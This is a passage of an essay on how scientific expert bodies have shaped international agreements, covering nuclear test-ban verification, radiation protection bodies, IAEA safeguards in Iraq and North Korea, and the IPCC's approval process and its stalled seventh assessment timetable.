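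The two countries signed the treaty in May 1972. It allowed each of them two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors apiece, which they reduced to one site each in 1974. Cameron, a historian of American missile defence, writes that the 1972 agreements fitted well with the ideas of the economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory. By 1985, however, Schelling thought that arms control had gone wrong.

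It is harder to show that the Soviet government signed because of what its scientists had learned. Adler himself lists other motives: Soviet leaders saw that the United States was ahead in technology and was about to put several warheads on each missile, and they wanted recognition as equals, better relations with the West and money for the civilian economy. These motives could explain why they wanted some agreement, but they explain less well why it limited defences, which most governments had regarded as harmless. The scientists' account seems necessary to explain that limit.

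The United States gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 and withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. His government had come to care more about this danger, which the arms controllers' theory about two large nuclear powers was not designed for, although nobody had disproved the theory. Russia objected but could not stop the withdrawal, and the treaty's joint commission consisted of the two governments' own delegates.

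### How Soviet politics affected scientists' influence

In the 1980s the same kinds of contacts affected Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defences. Evangelista found in *The Paradox of State Strength* (1995) that these contacts worked better under the old, centralised Soviet system than after its reform.

The few Soviet scientists who could reach the leadership did not need to win over a parliament or the press. Evgenii Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, was one of them. In 1986 his colleagues and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which Western governments had never been able to do. Soviet officers disliked having foreigners there, but they could not prevent it once Gorbachev had agreed. On the American side, officials far below the president handled the project's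 visas and export licences. Some sensitive equipment was cleared smoothly, but visiting Soviet scientists had trouble getting visas.

After 1989 Soviet scientists could campaign openly, but so could their opponents. Officers defended nuclear testing in the new parliament, and American supporters of missile defence found Russian partners of their own. Evangelista concludes that advocates of disarmament faced fewer constraints but had less success getting their policies carried out. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian scientists who worked together on nuclear security in the 1990s, similarly notes that many of their joint programmes eventually faltered.

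Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, thought Soviet leaders had accepted inspections because they expected to learn more from them than the Americans would. Evangelista replies that the most important Soviet concessions, such as opening a disputed radar station and a laser laboratory to American visitors, gave Soviet inspectors no access in return. In his later book, *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista claims only that such contacts were crucial “at times”. They mattered because they gave a closed society information and ideas it could not easily get elsewhere.

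Something similar may have happened in China. In May 1988 the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who was in Beijing to advise on a particle collider, met a group of Chinese scientists, several of whom worked on nuclear weapons. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the test-ban treaty in 1996. Wang suggests that the dialogue may have helped persuade the government, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

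### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Governments can also ask scientists from rival countries to answer a technical question together. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to find out whether a country could secretly break a ban on nuclear tests.

The Americans had political reasons for asking. The Science Advisory Committee supported a ban partly because it would freeze the American lead in weapons design. One member, the physicist Herbert York, objected that scientists were not competent to judge the national interest. Wiesner answered that nobody else was an expert on arms control either. Even the official studies mixed technical and political questions. According to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the government had told one working group to compare what each side would lose by stopping its tests and to assess whether anyone could monitor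 a ban.

Governments chose the delegates. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville describes a single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada facing separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. In practice, the conference was between the West and the Soviet Union. The scientists could recommend a system but could not commit anyone to build it.

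The experts agreed unanimously on a report in seven weeks. It explained how to detect the sound waves an explosion sends through air and water, the seismic waves it sends through the ground, and the radio signals and radioactive debris it produces. N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* describes a proposed network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten on ships, spaced from 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometres apart.

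Underground tests were the main difficulty, because their seismic waves can look like those of an earthquake. The scientists thought the network could usually tell the two apart if the explosion had the force of at least five kilotons of TNT, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes their estimate that, even then, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would be impossible to distinguish from such an explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the suspicious sites. Eisenhower welcomed the report, stressing that Soviet experts had accepted it, and offered to negotiate a ban on that basis.

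The five-kiloton figure was based on only one underground test, in 1957, as TIME's *The Atom* reported. In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests and found that underground explosions produced weaker seismic signals than the scientists had assumed, so the threshold for the same network was closer to 20 kilotons. The White House published the new findings in January 1959, and American diplomats had to tell the Soviet Union that the report both sides had accepted in August was wrong.

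The Soviet government suspected a trick. The new data were sound, but they suited Americans who opposed a ban. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records one American scientist explaining that the new data were considerably more reliable than the earlier data. At the same meeting, officials discussed how the United States would look better if the talks broke down over controls than over the link between a test ban and wider disarmament. John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, soon wanted to change the aims of the negotiations until someone developed a better detection system.

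Further research complicated the dispute. American scientists showed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Others proposed better instruments, which would detect smaller explosions but also many more earthquakes. In March 1962, American and British experts estimated that Western stations outside the Soviet Union detected about 125 shallow seismic events a year inside the country (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, 1962). The Geneva network would detect about 1,000, and someone would have to decide which of them might be explosions.

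Seismologists could not determine how many of those events inspectors needed to visit. If an inspection can catch a cheat, even a few each year may deter cheating, but how few is enough depends on how much cheating a government is willing to risk. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three, and neither number came from a scientific calculation.

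In 1959, Panofsky led the American team at a second technical conference, on how to detect nuclear tests in space. According to TIME, the scientists took less than three weeks to agree on a plan, which included a patrol of five or six satellites. Even so, Panofsky decided that the attempt to keep science and politics apart had failed. Whenever the delegations disagreed, the Soviet scientists said monitoring would be easier and the Americans said it would be harder, as their governments would have wanted.

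In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. According to Wang, historians generally attribute the treaty to John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev's change of outlook after the Cuban missile crisis, not to better instruments. The technical talks still affected what the treaty covered. Panofsky thought the ban on tests in space depended heavily on the 1959 conference, and the politicians dropped the hard question of underground tests, which the seismologists had failed to settle.

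Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next thirty years, and the data showed that seismic monitoring worked far better than the negotiators had feared. The network proposed in 1958 would have been more capable than governments said they needed. Richards and Zavales point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical problems had all become apparent by 1963. Scientists did not have enough data to resolve them until much later.

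### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996

The next joint technical group, the Group of Scientific Experts, had far more time. The disarmament committee in Geneva set it up in 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, to work out how countries could share seismic data. In 1970 the committee was still finding out which countries had seismic stations. When the Earth Physics Branch, a Canadian government agency, first assessed the replies, only 33 of 54 countries had described stations on their territory.

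Governments nominated the group's members, mostly seismologists, who worked by consensus. The group could design and test a monitoring system, but it had no mandate to say whether a ban was desirable or how much monitoring would be enough. This limit kept it out of the argument that had ruined the work of 1958 and let it continue when the political talks stopped, as they did for most of the 1980s.

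Members still disagreed along political lines. Western countries wanted to exchange full recordings of seismic waves, while the Soviet Union long preferred only summary measurements, such as the time and strength of a signal. The group's first worldwide trial, in 1984, therefore used mainly the summaries. Soviet policy changed under Gorbachev, and the second trial, in 1991, included the recordings. The third began in 1995 with a prototype data centre near Washington. By then governments were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests and could base its monitoring on the group's working system.

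The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The network uses four of the five methods that the experts discussed in 1958, leaving out radio signals. An organisation in Vienna runs it and sends the data to member states. The organisation's staff can report where an event took place and how strong it was, but the treaty leaves each government to judge whether it was a nuclear explosion. An on-site inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 governments on the treaty's executive council.

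No such inspection has taken place, because the treaty has never entered into force. India blocked it in Geneva in August 1996, largely because the nuclear powers would not agree to a timetable for disarmament. The General Assembly then adopted the text without India's consent. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The network has nevertheless detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

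The experts' preparation probably saved the negotiators years, but it did not make governments want a ban. Seismologists had been ready for much of the 1980s, but governments were not ready until the Cold War had ended and the nuclear powers had less reason to develop new weapons.

### UNSCEAR and the radiation protection commission

Radiation protection required less cooperation than a test ban. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and alarmed people around the world. The following year the General Assembly created the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) to collect and assess data on radiation levels and their effects. The United States and Britain supported it partly because they hoped a scientific inquiry would relieve pressure on them to stop testing.

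UNSCEAR assesses how much radiation people receive and what harm it does, and leaves governments to decide what to do about it. Its member states, originally 15 and now 31, choose the scientists who represent them. In the 1950s it was hard to keep assessment separate from policy. Soviet representatives wanted the first report, in 1958, to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests, but most of the committee thought this lay outside its mandate. The report said instead that reducing people's exposure would benefit their health, and that ending contamination from nuclear explosions was one way to reduce it.

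That compromise kept the Soviet Union and the United States in the same committee. UNSCEAR's reports gave both sides common estimates of how much fallout was reaching people's food and bones, so they could argue instead about whether the tests were worth the harm. The members resisted widening their task. When the head of the UN's environment programme later proposed that UNSCEAR also cover other hazards, only 8 of its 21 representatives were in favour.

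The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is older and more independent. Radiologists founded it at a medical congress in 1928, when doctors were harming themselves with X-rays. The commission chooses its own members, without government appointments. It uses UNSCEAR's estimates and other research to recommend how much radiation workers, patients and the public should receive. The recommendations are not binding, but most countries base their radiation laws on them, usually through the IAEA's safety standards or, in Europe, a binding EU directive.

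The ICRP has to decide questions that science alone cannot settle. At low doses, any extra cancers are too few to detect among those that occur anyway, so the commission assumes, as a precaution, that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small the dose. The French Academy of Sciences argued in 2005 that this probably exaggerates the danger of low doses. The commission also has to decide how much risk is acceptable at work, and critics ask why a self-selected group of specialists should decide this for everyone else.

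Governments that disagree with the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) keep their own rules. In 1990, new studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors led the ICRP to recommend lowering the limit on workers' radiation dose from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. European countries adopted the new limit, but the United States kept the limit of 50 for workers in its nuclear industry. It faced no penalty, and its decision had little effect on people abroad.

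Experts have had so much success in radiation protection partly because a country that lowers its dose limits protects its own workers whether or not other countries do the same. By contrast, stopping weapons tests or limiting missile defences exposes a country to the risk that its rival will cheat. The ICRP's authority is therefore weak evidence of how governments would treat an expert body whose recommendations required them to trust one another.

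### How the IAEA measures nuclear material

The IAEA, which some people now propose as a model for an AI agency, inspects nuclear industries that governments and companies own. American consultants had judged this arrangement inadequate in 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material.

The agency separates measurement from judgement. Its inspectors belong to a technical secretariat, which reports what it finds. The director general hires them, although a government can refuse to admit a particular inspector. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, decides whether a country has broken its obligations and whether to report it to the UN Security Council, which alone can order sanctions or force.

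Safeguards depend on an agreed threshold for how much nuclear material matters. The agency calls this threshold a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It also sets a target for how quickly inspectors should notice that such a quantity is missing, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

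| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month if separated, three months if still in used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if unused, three months if in used fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

These figures are technical estimates that governments have accepted, and critics consider some of them too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a modern design could use less.

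To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors check the operator's accounts:

*M* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*

Here *B* is the stock at the beginning of the period, *R* is what the plant received, *S* is what it shipped out, *E* is the stock at the end, and *M* is the material unaccounted for. If measurements were exact, *M* would be zero unless someone had taken material, but every measurement has some error.

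At a large plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a typical error in *M* of 1 per cent of that amount would be 80 kilograms. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less, inspectors could raise the alarm only when *M* exceeded about 1.65 times the typical error, or 132 kilograms. They would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it were at least twice that size, about 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. Because accounting alone cannot reliably detect smaller thefts, the agency also uses cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

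A technical finding does not automatically lead governments to act. In November 2003 the IAEA secretariat reported to the agency's Board that Iran had hidden uranium enrichment and other nuclear work for many years. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, and the Board did not formally declare that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement until September 2005. Twelve governments abstained from that vote.

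### Iraq's hidden programme and the reforms of the 1990s

Accounts of declared nuclear material can be fully accurate and still miss a bomb programme. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, checked the fuel that Iraq had declared, and found none missing. Without the inspectors' knowledge, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment elsewhere at Tuwaitha and at other sites. The inspectors had little practical ability to look inside buildings that Iraq had not declared.

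After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying away large magnets while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. The magnets belonged to machines for separating uranium isotopes by a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. Western experts had hardly expected anyone to try it again. The following month the IAEA's Board of Governors declared Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, its first such finding against any country.

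The Board then confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and required governments to hand over designs for new plants much earlier. Inspectors began to wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium, and to use intelligence from governments. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, sometimes at two hours' notice.

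North Korea tested these powers almost at once. In 1992 the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but China opposed sanctions, and the United States negotiated its own deal with North Korea in 1994. The technical reform had worked, since the inspectors had caught the discrepancy, but it gave them no way to enter sites when North Korea refused.

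Governments also kept control over how far the reforms applied to them, because the Additional Protocol binds only countries that accept it. It is in force in more than 140 countries, but Brazil and Egypt have not signed it, and Iran signed without ratifying it.

### Iraq and the Security Council in 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously to send inspectors back to Iraq, which had kept them out for four years. The IAEA, under its director general Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme. A separate UN commission under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

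On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had tried to buy strong aluminium tubes, which American officials believed were for enriching uranium, but the inspectors thought they were for rockets. Documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries. Blix was less definite about the other weapons. He said that Iraq had become more cooperative and that his remaining work would take months.

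France, Russia and Germany thought the inspections were working and should continue. The United States and Britain argued that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed and had failed to do so. More inspections could have reduced the uncertainty about weapons, but the council would still have had to decide how much doubt to accept and who should bear the risk of being wrong. The Bush administration also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein from power, and findings about aluminium tubes were unlikely to change that.

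The IAEA's history in Iraq made it easier to dismiss. On 16 March 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney said that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had underestimated Iraq before. It had done so before 1991, when its inspectors saw only what Iraq declared. But by then they had spent most of a decade dismantling Iraq's nuclear programme and knew it better than anyone outside the country.

The United States and Britain gave up seeking a second resolution on 17 March, the inspectors left, and the invasion began three days later. In autumn 2004, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion reported that the country had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

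## How the climate panel ties scientists to governments

In 2003 the United States could dismiss the inspectors' findings on Iraq partly because it had not helped write them. Governments cannot as easily dismiss the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), because its members are states and their delegates approve the summary of every report line by line. Few other expert reports have such official standing. But governments that disagree about climate policy also bring their disagreements into the panel, and since 2024 they have been unable to agree even on when it should publish its next reports.

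### From Villach to an intergovernmental panel

In October 1985 scientists from several countries met in Villach, Austria, at the invitation of UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions. They attended as individuals. They agreed that in the first half of the 21st century the world would probably warm more than it ever had in human history, and they urged scientists and policymakers to start examining policies together. Governments had just signed the Vienna Convention on ozone, and Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted a climate treaty next. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to press for action.

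*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes two responses to Villach. The three sponsoring organisations set up the first, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, in July 1986 and nominated two members each. The group had no budget, no defined list of topics and no duty to report to any government. One observer compared its six members to private consultants to the heads of the three organisations. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and member of the group, recalled that it had “no money and no muscle”.

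In 1987 a private foundation paid for two workshops under the group's name, where participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala doubts that science could support a single threshold for so many natural and social systems, and he regards choosing a tolerable amount of warming as a value judgement that scientists were not qualified to make. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto went further and called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, although no government had agreed to any such cut.

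The second response began in Washington, where federal agencies disagreed about how to answer Tolba's letter. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it, although Agrawala suspects that the department also resented a rival to its own assessment. The agencies compromised by proposing an “intergovernmental mechanism” to assess the science. This suited officials who wanted delay, because it meant more study, as well as those who wanted a treaty, because it would draw in other governments. The United States also hoped to stop Tolba from dominating climate policy as he had the ozone talks.

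The WMO's Executive Council asked for such a body in June 1987, and the panel first met in November 1988, with Bolin as its chairman. The council made its request before the 1987 workshops and the Toronto conference, which some participants later credited with the panel's creation. The scientists at Villach had put the subject on the agenda, but divided policymakers in one powerful country then chose the form of the institution, the part Haas expected experts to influence most.

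Trust was another reason for the choice, alongside American politics. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* quotes Bolin's answer to a colleague who doubted that the world needed another assessment. Bolin said that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part. Six eminent men with no link to governments would have been unlikely to solve that problem.

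### One assessment, step by step

Each assessment takes five to eight years and consists of three main reports and a synthesis. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or ways to reduce emissions. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, Hughes describes the procedure to help people design a similar panel on antimicrobial resistance (AMR).

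The 195 member governments first decide to produce a report and elect a bureau of scientists to lead the work. Each working group has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Experts then draft an outline of the chapters at a scoping meeting, and governments approve it, as they did in February 2025 for the seventh assessment. This gives governments a say, before the writing begins, in which questions the authors answer.

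Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate authors, and the bureau of each working group chooses among the nominees based on expertise, region and gender. Authors are unpaid. Governments differ greatly in how well they handle nominations. For the fourth assessment, only about half of developing countries' national contact points nominated anyone, compared with more than 90 per cent in developed countries. Some scientists in developing countries complained that their contact points did not know the relevant researchers or cared more about politics than qualifications.

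The IPCC's sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, had more than 700 authors, according to Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*. Outside experts comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft and a draft summary, and governments comment again on the final version of the summary. The authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the answers. Working Group I's 2021 report had 234 authors and drew 78,007 comments, about 333 per author. The three main reports together drew nearly 200,000 comments.

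Government delegates and some of the authors then meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers. The chair puts each sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the underlying chapters support the new wording. Delegates decide by consensus. If they cannot reach it, the report explains their differing views and, if they ask, records them. Governments then accept the full report without negotiating its text. Authors may still have to make a chapter consistent with the approved summary.

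Far fewer governments participate actively in the IPCC than belong to it. Hughes reports that about 120 attend plenary sessions and about 40 regularly take part in making decisions and approving documents. Approval meetings often overrun, and delegates whose travel is paid for by the IPCC's trust fund may have to fly home before the end. A government that stays silent formally consents to the summary, but its officials may learn little from the process.

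### “Appreciable” and “discernible”: Madrid, 1995

The best-known wording change came in November 1995, when governments met in Madrid to approve Working Group I's summary for the second assessment. The scientists had written that the balance of evidence suggested an “appreciable” human influence on climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both large oil exporters, objected to this and other strong wording. By participants' later accounts, the meeting considered more than twenty adjectives before Bolin proposed one that everyone could accept. The published sentence reads, “The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate.”

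The change from "appreciable" to "discernible" weakened what the sentence implied about the size of the effect, because a discernible influence need only be large enough to detect, not large enough to matter. It kept the claim that scientists could now detect a human influence, which was the main advance on the 1990 report. Governments also kept a nearby statement that the observed warming was unlikely to be entirely natural.

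The approval caused trouble afterwards. Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter on detecting human influence, revised it after the meeting to address comments and match the summary, as the procedure required. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, who had taken no part in the assessment, alleged in the *Wall Street Journal* that its authors had corrupted peer review. The IPCC's leaders defended Santer, and the chapter's main conclusion had not changed. But the report was easy to attack because its text had changed after a meeting of diplomats.

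The panel also restricted interventions by industry and environmental groups after the Madrid meeting. Until then, these groups could speak during line-by-line approval. At Madrid, observers noticed the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, apparently to slow the meeting down.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, proposed three tests for whether scientific advice is likely to affect decisions. Credibility is whether the evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate. Salience is whether the advice is relevant to the decisions users face. Legitimacy is whether users see the process as unbiased and fair to different values and interests. Efforts to improve an assessment on one test can make it worse on another.

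Government approval mainly raises legitimacy. A delegation that has argued over every sentence can't easily say later that foreigners imposed the result. According to Buck and colleagues, the approved summary becomes an official view of climate change that diplomats in the UN climate talks seldom question. Approval can also raise salience, because governments choose the outline and their officials read the drafts before publication.

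The main drawback of government involvement is lost credibility. Many people regard the summaries as political bargains, and Agrawala thinks this has at times undermined trust in them. The extent of the damage depends on the audience. The American energy officials who rejected the Villach report said they did so because no officials had taken part, so for them government involvement was a condition of believing the science, or at least of admitting that they did. A researcher who sees a strong sentence weakened will trust the summary less because governments were involved.

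Approval can also lower salience. Working Group III's draft summary included figures that compared emissions from countries at different income levels. Governments removed them at a meeting in Berlin in April 2014. Several middle-income countries feared that others would use the comparison to demand cuts from them. The figures stayed in the full report, but the summary, which was written for ministers, lost information directly relevant to the negotiations.

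In both Madrid and Berlin, approval made the summary weaker or less complete than the authors wanted. A consensus rule would tend to have this effect because any determined government can hold out against a sentence it dislikes, while the authors can refuse a claim that their chapters do not support. An approved summary is therefore more likely to suffer from understatement than from the exaggeration that critics such as Seitz alleged.

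### What the reports contributed to the climate treaties

The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and the UN General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December. Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the talks for most of that time, told Agrawala that the panel's intergovernmental form had educated many officials about climate change and made them more willing to negotiate. Hughes treats the convention as the measure of the panel's success.

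Ripert was in a good position to know, but his testimony does not establish what would have happened without the panel. Agrawala argues that scientists already understood climate change in 1985 at least as well as they understood ozone depletion when governments signed the Vienna Convention. Tolba lacked a coalition of influential governments that wanted a treaty. A convention signed in the late 1980s would probably have been a bare framework without limits on emissions. Because the 1992 convention set no binding limits either, the panel's contribution is easier to see in the number of governments willing to sign than in what they promised.

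In later treaties, the panel and the negotiators influenced each other. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report, states that the panel's findings contributed to this commitment. Hughes calls it the best-known example of the reverse, in which negotiators set a goal that the panel then has to assess. Small island states had campaigned for 1.5°C for years, and in Paris governments asked the IPCC for a special report on the effects of that much warming. The report appeared in 2018. Hughes's account fits the order of events better, although the islands' case had drawn on earlier science about rising seas.

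The Paris Agreement also gave the assessments a formal use for the first time. Every five years, governments review their collective progress in a "global stocktake" before they set new national targets, using the IPCC's reports as a source of the best available science. The ozone treaty's panels have a similar role, but their reports inform decisions that can bind every party, while the climate stocktake leaves each government to choose its own target.

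### Why agreement on causes did not settle who should cut

By the 1990s most governments had accepted the panel's account of what causes warming. In 1997 they agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* calls a modest first attempt to limit greenhouse gases. The protocol set targets only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it.

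Cost explains much of the difference from ozone. A handful of companies made CFCs and could sell substitutes. Carbon dioxide comes from the energy used in nearly every part of an economy, so a serious response meant rebuilding power systems, transport and heavy industry. Agrawala adds that officials had begun to realise this by 1985.

Climate science can also estimate how much more carbon dioxide would bring the world to a given temperature, but it can't determine how countries should divide that amount. The estimate is possible because warming depends roughly on all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The 2021 report estimated that the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and have an even chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C. Countries have already emitted more than half of that.

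Suppose governments had agreed to divide the 500 billion tonnes. In 2020 India had about 18 per cent of the world's people and produced about 7 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The United States had about 4 per cent of the people and produced about 13 per cent.

| Rule for dividing 500 billion tonnes | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per person | 90 billion | 20 billion |
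| In proportion to emissions in 2020 | 35 billion | 65 billion |

Both rows use the same physics. If the rule also counted past emissions, the United States would already have used more than an equal share. India argues that countries that grew rich on fossil fuels should make the largest cuts, while some industrialised countries want large emerging economies to make ambitious cuts too.

The disagreement affects the science itself when authors must choose assumptions. Thiagarajan Jayaraman, who represents India at the IPCC, complains that the models behind its emissions scenarios take too little account of historical responsibility and of what poorer countries need to develop. A model designed to find the cheapest way to cut emissions worldwide will often place large cuts in countries where they cost least, regardless of who pays. Modellers who agree about the equations may still have built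 in a view of fairness that Indian officials do not share.

### Haas's doubts and the defenders' reply

The IPCC as an organisation does not meet Haas's four-part definition of an epistemic community. Its members are governments, and under its own rules its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The scientists who write the reports share causal beliefs about warming and, within each discipline, standards of evidence, but the rule against prescription prevents them from pursuing a common policy through the panel. Bolin and the small circle who organised the Villach meetings came closer to the definition, and the panel partly took over their work.

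Haas doubted that such close supervision helps. He and Casey Stevens wrote, in an article Skodvin quotes, that “the more autonomous and independent science is from policy, the greater its potential influence”. With David McCabe, he argued that the United States had wanted an intergovernmental panel to control the discussion of what governments should do. An American official chaired the first Working Group III, which then dealt with policy responses, and the United States reportedly used the position to argue that its existing measures worked and that further action was not urgent.

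Skodvin gives the defenders' reply. Before 1991 governments had no other forum for negotiating climate policy. Their arguments in the third working group may have left the scientists in the first working group freer to carry out their assessment. She also suggests that the direct channel the panel opened between scientists and officials helped keep climate change on the international agenda for more than thirty years.

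In the whaling commission, governments could influence the advice through the scientists they sent to write it. In the IPCC, governments negotiate the summary after the authors have written the chapters, so political pressure is strongest at a stage when outsiders can compare the two. This offers the science some protection, which Haas underrates. His argument about interests is stronger. The panel has kept nearly two hundred governments working from one account of the causes of climate change, but there is much less evidence that it persuaded the most reluctant governments to change their goals.

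### The timetable of the seventh assessment

The seventh assessment began in July 2023. Robert Vautard, a French climate scientist who co-chairs Working Group I, told Reuters that governments usually approve the timetable in “a matter of minutes”. This time they failed to approve it at six meetings in a row, beginning in Istanbul in January 2024. They disagree about whether all three main reports should appear before November 2028, when the second global stocktake ends at a UN climate summit.

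Delegates had narrowed their proposals to four by the sixth meeting, in Addis Ababa in October 2026 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
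| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The first option follows a plan from the scientists who lead the working groups. Even this option would not fit the stocktake perfectly, because the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028 and only the physical science report would be out by then. The other two reports would reach ministers shortly before the summit.

The European Union, small island states and the group of least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. They say negotiators would otherwise have to rely on reports from 2021 and 2022, although the average global temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level for the first time. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) names Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus as supporters of publishing the second and third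 reports in 2029. Kenya and China have also asked for more time.

These countries argue that haste would exclude people. The IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, and many scientists in poorer countries have to fit unpaid work for the panel around their jobs. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very quick process “wouldn't be inclusive”. Russia's economy ministry said that tying the reports to the negotiations threatened the panel's independence. Opponents of delay note that several of the countries pushing hardest for it are large oil producers, and Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, accused some countries of stalling.

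Both sides can appeal to Cash and colleagues' tests. A report that arrives after the summit loses salience, while a rushed one may lose credibility and legitimacy. Kenya's complaint has substance, since Hughes found that authors in developing countries often lacked research assistants, access to journals or a reliable internet connection, and that some dropped out. But the least developed countries have the fewest scientists, and they want the reports in 2028. Zambia thought this was possible if the panel gave such countries more support and avoided overlapping reviews. Fairness to poor countries therefore does not seem to require delay, though outsiders cannot tell how many governments sincerely believe it does.

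Governments at the Addis Ababa meeting also failed to agree on a budget, and Jim Skea, the IPCC's chairman, suspended the meeting. They met again online in December and agreed on money for 2027, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. They also postponed funding for some of the meetings that the main reports depend on, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч*, which cites Climate Home News. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Vautard called the announcement “misleading” because the work would go on only “under very difficult conditions”.

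Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that Skea had warned the panel could publish in time for the stocktake only if governments decided before the end of 2026. By that measure, the countries that wanted a later date have largely got their way without persuading the others or winning a vote, because a consensus rule favours whichever side gains from having no decision.

### The American withdrawal

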